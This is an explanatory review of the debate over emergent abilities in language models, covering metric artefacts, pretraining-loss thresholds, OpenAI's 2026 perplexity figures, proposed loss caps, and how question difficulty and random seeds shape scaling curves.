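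Berti and colleagues say that this analysis counted a jump only if the emergence score was above 100, meaning that the overall change was more than a hundred times the median step. They would also accept scores between 20 and 100, though their own example of a jump to 90% scores only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues give no cut-off in their text. They say that the score only suggests emergence, so they checked it against the hand labels. Those labels involve no cut-off and single out the same kind of metric, so a more lenient threshold would probably not overturn the result.

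The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it has to be compared with how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Several of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as the scores for gender stereotypes, and apply to so few tasks that few jumps could appear under them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some of the jumps are due to chance, given the number of possible combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate a million combinations from at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around 10 model families, but these numbers multiply to 88,000, and not every task uses every metric. Chance is most plausible as an explanation for small or irregular rises. It is a poor explanation for GPT-3's addition, where accuracy rose from almost nothing to 80%.

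Because LaMDA's outputs on BIG-Bench were public, Schaeffer and colleagues could run a more direct test. They picked multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy jumped and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks and add that accuracy on a task about Swahili and English proverbs had not jumped.

A smooth Brier curve may not mean that learning was smooth. Some of LaMDA's steady improvement at sizes below the jump could come from the drop in overconfidence that Wei and colleagues had noticed in its larger models. Ruling this out would require checking whether the gap between the right and wrong options also widened at those sizes.

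### Jumps made to order in vision networks

If a metric can produce a jump, it should be possible to create one where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with networks that process images. The first was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trained on small photographs from the CIFAR100 dataset. Its squared error fell smoothly as the network grew. They then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. For some cut-offs, the share of reconstructed images rose sharply at a certain network size, and the curve looked much like the one for BIG-Bench's chemical elements task.

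They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters, and LeNets, an older type of network, to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. A jump appeared when a network got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row, especially when the graph included few network sizes.

Miranda described the vision experiments to AIhub as the earlier language-model experiment in reverse. His group had made a jump disappear in language models by replacing a harsh metric with a soft one, and they made one appear in vision networks by replacing a soft metric with a harsh one. Because they changed nothing else, these experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Similar curves are weak evidence of a shared cause, since many processes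 produce a flat line followed by a rise.

Scoring each question as right or wrong is not enough to make the score on a whole test jump. LeNet's ordinary accuracy counts each image as right or wrong, just as a multiple-choice test does with each question, and the average over many images still rose smoothly. Stanford HAI suggests that nobody had reported emergent abilities in vision models because vision researchers don't use harsh metrics, but ordinary accuracy is harsh in this way too.

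A multiple-choice benchmark score jumps only if many of the questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why they would. An analogy Schaeffer gave in Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* illustrates this. Suppose a coach tests 100 basketball players and passes only those who make 90% of their shots. If 99 of them fall just short, the pass rate is 1%, and a tiny improvement by everyone would raise it to nearly 100%. If their skills were more spread out, the same improvement would raise only a few players above the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* generalizes this by writing the score as the probability that a hidden quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. How fast that probability changes depends on how tightly the values of Z cluster near τ.

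### Jumps that remain

On some tasks, the jump remains even with partial credit. The clearest example is phonetic transliteration, where Wei and colleagues saw a jump even under BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues respond in their appendix with simulations in which BLEU and a version of ROUGE drop sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, for instance from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it looks for matching runs of up to four words and a three-word answer has no run of four. These metrics give partial credit but are far from linear, so a jump under them is weak evidence against the mirage account.

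The reply doesn't address the loss, which also has a large kink on transliteration, as Wei emphasises. The derivation assumes that loss is smooth. If loss has a kink at the same model size as the score, the kink can't come from converting loss into a score. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book published in 2026, still presents loss and token probabilities as following a smooth power law even when scores jump. That holds for loss averaged over all text and for some tasks, but evidently not for every task.

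Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. For exact match, the formula can't produce such a curve if p rises steadily, because p^L then rises too. A fall followed by a rise means that the underlying probability, or the way the errors cluster, changed direction.

Other researchers have also found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues saw a turning point on exam questions with both the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs from different random seeds still split into clusters when scored by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps still appear in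 the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claims between the preprint and the published version, and the experiments support the later wording. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the end of that year, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also allowed that some jumps may come from a real break in the power law and others from the metric.

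The results in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" don't support what Schaeffer told Stanford HAI when the preprint came out, that if artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". They are too narrow, since they come from rescoring a few arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks after the fact. To predict an ability, researchers have to choose a suitable metric beforehand and know what score on it corresponds to that ability.

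### When only the whole answer counts

Wei's main objection is that exact match is often the metric people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that partial credit is a poor measure of whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the mathematical form of a metric doesn't settle the question, because how well the metric reflects mastery of the task also matters.

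Miranda answers in the interview with AIhub that people don't grade each other this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do arithmetic. He accepts that users may want accuracy for their own purposes, but advises them to expect sharp jumps if they use it.

These positions are compatible if describing a model is kept separate from forecasting it. Exact match measures whether a user can rely on the model's sums, while partial credit may show earlier that the model is getting close to that reliability. Wei granted that a smooth metric would be "very significant" if it could predict the metric that matters, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, because the mirage paper doesn't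 explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Schaeffer and others returned to the problem in 2024, as did the developers of a forecasting method called PassUntil.

Much of the argument in the LessWrong thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* was about whether metrics had been chosen in hindsight. One commenter objected that researchers had chosen accuracy before they knew about the jumps, and had brought in edit distance afterwards to explain the jumps away. Almost any curve looks smooth under some transformation chosen after seeing the data. Another replied that people could easily have thought of partial credit in advance because it is a natural idea, and predicted that if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score, most benchmarks will keep showing gradual progress under them. The first commenter then asked what anyone had successfully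 predicted with these metrics so far.

A third commenter gave the example of a model that can design 90% of a pathogen, which may be harmless, while one that can design all of it is deadly. If evaluators could measure the first 90%, they would have some warning. The commenter saw this as a reason to look for continuous measures of dangerous abilities, although these are likely to be difficult to design.

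### Barak on tasks with many steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, takes a middle position in his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can reach grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle quickly rises from almost zero to almost certain. He agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that steady improvement can produce such a jump, but he doesn't conclude that every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks also require clearing a threshold.

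Reasoning is his main example. A model that works through a problem in writing has to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can ruin every later step. The formula for exact match applies again, with steps in place of tokens. On a 100-step solution, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish correctly in 0.6% of cases. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of cases, and at 99.9% in 90%. A small improvement in reliability per step turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. This is a real change in what people can do with the model, even though no single step improved abruptly.

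In principle, a forecaster could measure how well models do at each step of a task and calculate when they will be able to complete the whole task. Barak objects that for many real tasks nobody knows what the steps are, especially before anyone has solved the task. He argues that even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, its developers may therefore be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not. Researchers can score an addition answer digit by digit, but a mathematical proof or a large program has no such obvious division, and someone who could list all the necessary steps in advance would already have most of the solution.

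He also mentions a case in which scoring the output with a smoother metric would not remove the jump. In 2022 he and his co-workers trained networks to learn parities, that is, to determine whether the number of ones among certain input digits is odd or even. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly during training. Only the network's weights on the relevant digits showed gradual progress, and the researchers had to know which digits those were to measure it.

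## Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some jumps remain even under partial-credit metrics, so the scoring of answers can't be the only cause. Du and colleagues propose that certain tasks have a threshold in pretraining loss. Models do no better than guessing on these tasks until their loss falls below it, however many parameters they have. On this account, large models showed the abilities first only because they were the first to reach a low enough loss.

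A threshold in pretraining loss explains cases that don't fit a threshold in model size. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better-filtered text, which let a smaller model learn more.

### Twelve tasks, one threshold

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them roughly 200 checkpoints with many different losses, and evaluated these on six English tests and six Chinese ones.

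| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rise from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rise from the start |
| Questions about a given text | RACE | C3 | Rise from the start |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rise from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
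| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 |

On the eight tests where scores rose from the start, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99. On the other four it was weaker, between −0.83 and −0.90, because their scores were flat at first. Checkpoints from models of different sizes had nearly the same scores when they had the same loss, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly.

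A checkpoint from the middle of a run isn't quite the same as a finished model, because developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, to completion on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also largely fell on common curves. All of them stayed close to chance on the four threshold tests. This fits the hypothesis, but it means the evidence for a rise below a loss of 2.2 comes from just three training runs.

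Du and colleagues also checked LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, reading the losses and scores off Meta's published graphs. For each task, most points again fell on a single curve. The 65-billion-parameter model was an exception in the first tenth of its training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed the curves. The results support the claim that loss matters more than size. They don't test the threshold, because the graphs covered six question-answering and commonsense tasks, none of which were among the four with a threshold.

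### The threshold under other metrics

Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the flat stretch by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score. Both measures improved markedly once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score had also been improving before that, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over the four options. The earlier improvement may therefore reflect only a drop in overconfidence.

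They didn't try a different metric on the word problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and gets credit only if the final answer is exactly right. Accuracy on these problems could stay flat for a stretch even without a threshold in the loss, as in Barak's calculation for solutions with many steps. So only the two jumps on exam questions were shown to persist when the metric changed.

Du and colleagues suspect that a task's difficulty determines whether there is a flat stretch. RACE and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but a model can find the answers to RACE in the article it is given, while MMLU requires knowledge of subjects such as law, history or computer science. The comparison also counts against the idea that high-loss models score at chance on MMLU merely because they fail to answer in the required form, since the same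 failure should have kept their RACE scores at chance too.

Du and colleagues call it surprising that exams and word problems, in two languages, share a threshold, and difficulty doesn't explain it. The four tasks might depend on some common skill, but the experiment provides no evidence of what it is. Or the thresholds might differ by more than "about 2.2" suggests, since scores near chance are noisy and it's hard to tell where a gradual climb begins. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* put the turning point on its BIG-Bench tasks at a perplexity of 8, which is a loss of 2.08. That is close to 2.2, but the two losses were measured on different texts with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so the agreement may be a coincidence.

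### From a loss to a model size

Du and colleagues connect their threshold to the one that Wei and colleagues saw in model size. With the number of training tokens fixed, the loss follows

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the loss that an endlessly large model would reach on that much text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the smallest model that has it satisfies

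N = N₀ · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose L_∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. A threshold of 2.2 then corresponds to a model of about 10 N₀ parameters, a threshold of 2.0 to 55 N₀, and a threshold of 1.8 to over 2,000 N₀. The thresholds are equally far apart in loss, but going from 2.0 to 1.8 takes a much larger increase in model size than going from 2.2 to 2.0. No model of any size would reach a threshold of 1.7 or lower unless it were trained on more text.

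The formula converts a known loss threshold into a model size, but η has to be found by observation. The formula also doesn't explain why the published jumps are so steep. In Du and colleagues' data, scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually, and loss falls slowly as models grow. Plotted against model size, scores should therefore stay flat and then rise moderately. The steep rise on Wei and colleagues' MMLU graph is probably due partly to the wide gap in size between the last two Chinchilla models.

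### Why a model might ignore part of its training data

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for thresholds. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and training favors whatever lowers the average loss over all the text. Storing facts about a rare subject lowers that average less than using the same capacity for patterns in common text. A small model may therefore learn nothing about the rare subject, even if it has enough room for it.

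Gu and colleagues tested this with invented people, whose details no model could have learned elsewhere. They wrote biographies of 320,000 such people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed the biographies with ordinary web pages. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on the mixture, then checked whether the models could correctly complete sentences about these details, such as a person's birthplace. When the share of biographies in the mixture was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to over 60%. Raising that share made the rise occur at a smaller model size.

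The share of biographies in the training data also had a threshold. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% or less of the training tokens, and 80% when they made up 40%.

More training didn't help below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters saw each one about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none. The loss on held-out biographies also changed abruptly, so the abruptness didn't come from scoring by exact match. Gu and colleagues got a similar result with a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

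They explain the jumps by comparing a model to someone who fills a knapsack with whatever is worth most per kilogram. Every biographical fact in the experiment is equally common, so each unit of capacity used for biographies lowers the average loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity, the next unit of capacity lowers it by Aα/M^(α+1), which shrinks as M grows. All the capacity goes to web text as long as this reduction is larger than the one a unit would bring if used for biographies.

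For example, suppose that in a model of 100 million parameters, an extra unit of capacity lowers the average loss by 10 points if it goes to web text and by 4 if it goes to biographies. With the α of 0.283 that Gu and colleagues measured for their web text, the gain from web text falls to 4 at about 204 million parameters. The model learns no biographies until it reaches that size, and then every extra parameter goes to biographies until it has learned them all. If the biographies take up 50 million parameters, accuracy on them rises from zero to 100% as the model grows by a quarter, from 204 million to 254 million parameters.

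The same reasoning gives a law for a single fact. To be worth storing, it must make up more than a certain fraction f of the training text, and

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

With α at 0.283, the predicted exponent is 1.283. Gu and colleagues measured 1.152 in an experiment where some biographies were far more common than others. If a model learns facts that occur at least 100 times in a given amount of text, a model ten times as large should learn facts that occur as few as 5 times under the predicted exponent, or 7 under the measured one. The theory is slightly off but gets the size of the effect about right.

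The oddest prediction of this explanation is that a model can learn more biographies when some are removed from its training data. If biographies keep the same share of the text, each remaining one appears more often, which could lift it over the threshold. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of them at random, it correctly answered 37% of the questions about the full set, about three quarters of what it could still have learned. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare and accuracy was near zero. This is stronger evidence than the curves alone, since other explanations of the jump give no reason to expect it.

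It is less clear how far the theory applies to Du and colleagues' threshold. The theory describes fully trained models that have run out of capacity, whereas Du and colleagues' models crossed a loss of 2.2 partway through training, with the number of parameters fixed. It also implies that facts of different frequency have different thresholds, so it doesn't explain why exams and word problems would share one. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in real text, which mixes facts of varying frequency and difficulty, because many small thresholds would add up to a gradual improvement. They do find that the power law roughly holds in real models. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models answered questions about more obscure subjects, as measured by visits to the subjects' Wikipedia pages.

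If the theory is right, a loss threshold holds only for one mixture of training text. Adding more mathematics to the mixture would make mathematical facts worth storing in a smaller model, which has a higher overall loss.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models with the same loss can differ considerably if they trained on different text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued pretraining Llama 2, a mostly English model, on Basque. They trained one version on Basque alone and another on a mix that was 20% English. They then measured perplexity on held-out Basque text and accuracy on four sets of Basque multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 26%.

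| Model | Text added | Perplexity in Basque | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter version with English gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of the 10,000 training steps, while the version without English never made a similar gain. On their own, these two results could fit a loss threshold between a perplexity of 3.35 and 3.58. The larger model's results rule that out, because the version without English had a slightly lower perplexity than the version with English but scored seven points less. For the smaller model in Indonesian, the Basque-style recipe without English also gave better perplexity (3.05 against 3.25) but worse accuracy (26.9% against 30.8%).

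Elhady and colleagues trace the difference to in-context learning. They built a test that has no instructions and requires no Basque. A prompt might contain several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a list without an answer. The original 7-billion-parameter model got 45% of such problems right. When it was trained further without English, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20%, while the version trained with English ended at 43%. A model that can't work out the task from solved examples will fail a Basque exam even if it knows Basque.

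The damage happened early in training. The parameters of the version without English changed more in its first ten steps than those of the other version did in its entire training. Including English for only the first tenth of training worked about as well as including it throughout. Training on Basque alone also worked about as well when the parameters were repeatedly averaged with their earlier values, which slowed the change.

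However, keeping in-context learning was not enough by itself to make a model accurate in Basque. A method that adjusts only a limited set of added parameters preserved most of the in-context learning ability, with a score of 40%, but reached only 28% accuracy in Basque. The effect of leaving out English also depends on the starting model. For Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque fairly well, the drop was less than one point.

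These results limit Du and colleagues' claim more than they refute it, since Du and colleagues kept the training text the same for all their models. The Basque experiment also measured loss only on Basque, and measuring it on English as well would probably have revealed that one version had forgotten something. Any single loss is an average over some chosen text, so it can miss a skill that the text hardly requires.

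### OpenAI's figures of November 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, before any later training, and links certain values to what the models could do. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the right token.

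| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Further transformative capabilities, expected | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so these values can't be compared with Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2, which was measured on a mixture of English and Chinese text.

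Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a common measure and to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit restrains abilities only if they depend closely on loss, so the proposal quickly drew attention to how strong that relationship is.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about five or six months at the new pace, compared with around three years at the old one.

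It is doubtful that the new pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The steep part of the curve could therefore reflect OpenAI catching up, after which the loss would fall more slowly again. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't insist on it. With so few models after the bend, it is hard to tell a temporary catch-up from a lasting change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

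### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI measured the loss on code, so a model trained on more code will do better on it without necessarily being better at anything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this objection and also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out text.

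Another doubt concerns the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 25 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, or 22.5 in total. If another tokenizer cuts the same passage into 22 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 1.02. The difference of 0.12 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. If it didn't, and the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, the models from GPT-4o onwards are better than they appear on the graph, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 may not be real.

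Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied models whose parameters anyone can download, using a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It applied the measure to code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the conclusions were nearly the same with each. The choice of code therefore looks like a less serious problem, though nobody has repeated the check on OpenAI's models.

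### Abilities that grow while the loss stands still

The figures also raise a more basic problem for the idea that abilities depend on loss. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but can do far more. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

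Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for downloadable models. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a function of loss after pretraining and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have happened without any fall in loss (95% interval 35% to 75%).

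If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and it could have less effect if companies responded to it. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

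The opposite mismatch between loss and ability appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster but two indices of capability showed no similar change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens before they answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not reflect this difference.

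A threshold in pretraining loss can therefore change over time. If an ability needed a loss of 0.76 in 2026, better training after pretraining may let a later model show it at a higher loss of 0.80. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 avoids this problem because they tested their models straight after pretraining, but hardly anyone uses a model without further training.

### Predicting an ability or recording it

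Pretraining loss can be used to predict a model's performance if another model has already been tested at the same loss. After testing their 32-billion-parameter model at a loss of 2.0, Du and colleagues could predict how a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would do on the same tests when it reached that loss. If performance on a task improves steadily as loss falls, one can also extend the curve to lower losses. Averages over many tasks tend to improve steadily. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who treated language models as programs for compressing text, found that average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with compression. Like the total loss, an average can change steadily even if some of the tasks in it have thresholds.

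Du and colleagues conclude that, for tasks with thresholds, one can't predict performance at a new, lower loss by extrapolating from models with higher loss. MMLU scores at losses above 2.2 showed no sign of the rise that begins there, and the team found the threshold by training models past it. They also say that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed.

Gu and colleagues come closer to real prediction. With their law, researchers can measure how common a fact must be for small models to learn it, then calculate which facts a larger model will learn. This requires knowing how often a fact occurs in the training text. That is feasible for a person's birthplace, but nobody knows what to count for an ability such as proving theorems.

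OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to new mathematics only after the event. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki made the statement about 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "further transformative capabilities" doesn't specify a task or a score, so many different results could count as confirming it and it is hard to say what would count against it. A forecast that could test the hypothesis would specify a task, a metric, a score and the loss at which a model will reach that score, before anyone has trained the model.

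## What a single curve hides: question difficulty, random seeds and model populations

Each point on a scaling curve averages over hundreds or thousands of questions and usually comes from a single training run. Averaging could produce a jump if scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions and cancel out for a while. A jump could also appear because the one model trained at a given size happened to learn a skill that another model of the same size would have missed. Other researchers suspect that the jumps come from studying too few models, and have looked for jumps in collections of thousands of models.

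### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty and drew a separate scaling curve for each group. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, forming a U-shaped curve. Scores on the easy questions rose, dipped and then rose steadily. At first the two patterns offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to improve again.

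Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard, and the scores change as follows.

| Relative training compute | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 24% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 45% | 65% |

The last column looks like the standard picture of an emergent ability, staying flat through three tenfold increases in compute and then rising sharply. The other two columns change at every step.

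The two halves can cancel exactly if the model answers by a habit unrelated to the right answer. For example, a model that knows nothing about the subject might always choose the longest option. If that option is right on a quarter of the questions, the model scores 25%, the same as a model that guesses. The questions where the habit happens to work look easy and the others look hard, but the total stays at chance level until the model learns something about the subject.

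Researchers therefore also need to be careful about how they measure difficulty. If they call a question hard because the models they are plotting did badly on it, the two curves will separate even if the models learned nothing but habits. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would reduce this problem but not remove it entirely, since models trained on similar text may share the same habits.

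Cancellation explains the flat stretch better than it explains the rise. In the table, the easy half gains 25 points between the fourth and fifth rows, a steeper rise than the whole test shows. Something other than averaging must make performance on the easy questions turn around at that size.

Wu and Lo use the pattern in a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the test by difficulty and, using only models from before the jump, fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones. They then extend both curves to larger models, and the forecast for the whole test lies between them.

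Fitting the halves separately helps only if the forecaster uses a different type of curve for each. A cubic through the first four scores predicts 23% at the next model size for the easy half and 27% for the hard half. Their average is 25%, the same as the forecast from the flat overall score. If a forecaster fits the same type of polynomial to both halves by least squares, the average of the two forecasts always equals the forecast from the average. To predict the jump, the forecaster has to choose a curve for the easy questions that lets scores recover after the dip. Wu and Lo had reason to expect this recovery because they had seen it on tests where the jump had already happened, so their forecasts are retrospective. Someone who applied the method to a new ability would be assuming that scores on its easy questions also recover.

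### Scores that fall before they rise

Researchers had already noticed U-shaped curves for whole tasks. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Wei and three co-workers then tested still larger models on the eleven winning tasks and reported in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023) that performance on six of them rose again.

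They attribute the fall to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one and that mid-sized models do instead. One example is the question "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", with three mammals and a lizard as options. A small model guesses and is right a quarter of the time. A larger one has learned which animals are mammals but ignores the "not", so it picks a mammal and is nearly always wrong. Only a model that also accounts for the "not" does better than guessing.

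In a prize-winning task, most questions contain such a trap, so the overall score falls. An ordinary exam may contain traps in only some questions, and gains on the others can hide the drop. The hard questions in Wu and Lo's study may be small inverse-scaling tasks inside ordinary benchmarks. If so, they belong in the same category as the U-shaped tasks that Wei cited against the metric explanation.

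### One training run per size

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Zhao and colleagues asked what a scaling curve would look like with hundreds of seeds at each model size instead of one.

Zhao and colleagues taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could succeed only if it had learned a method that works on numbers longer than those in its training. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, and received markers showing which digits belong together. One series of models had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer; the other had eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. They trained 200 models at each size.

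At many model sizes, some runs failed on most of the longer sums and others solved most of them, with few in between. As the models got larger, a greater share of runs solved most of these sums.

As a simplified example of how this can create a jump, suppose a failed run scores 0%, a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success rises gradually with model size.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One run per size | Another run per size |
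|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| 16 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |

The average over many runs climbs steadily, but anyone who trains one model per size will see only scores of 0% and 90%. In about 55% of cases, the result is a single leap from 0% to 90%. In about 44%, the curve falls back to 0% at least once. Where the leap happens is also partly luck. It is most likely between the third and fourth sizes, but it happens there in only 21% of all cases. The most common outcome at each size (the mode) also leaps there, because that is where success becomes more likely than failure.

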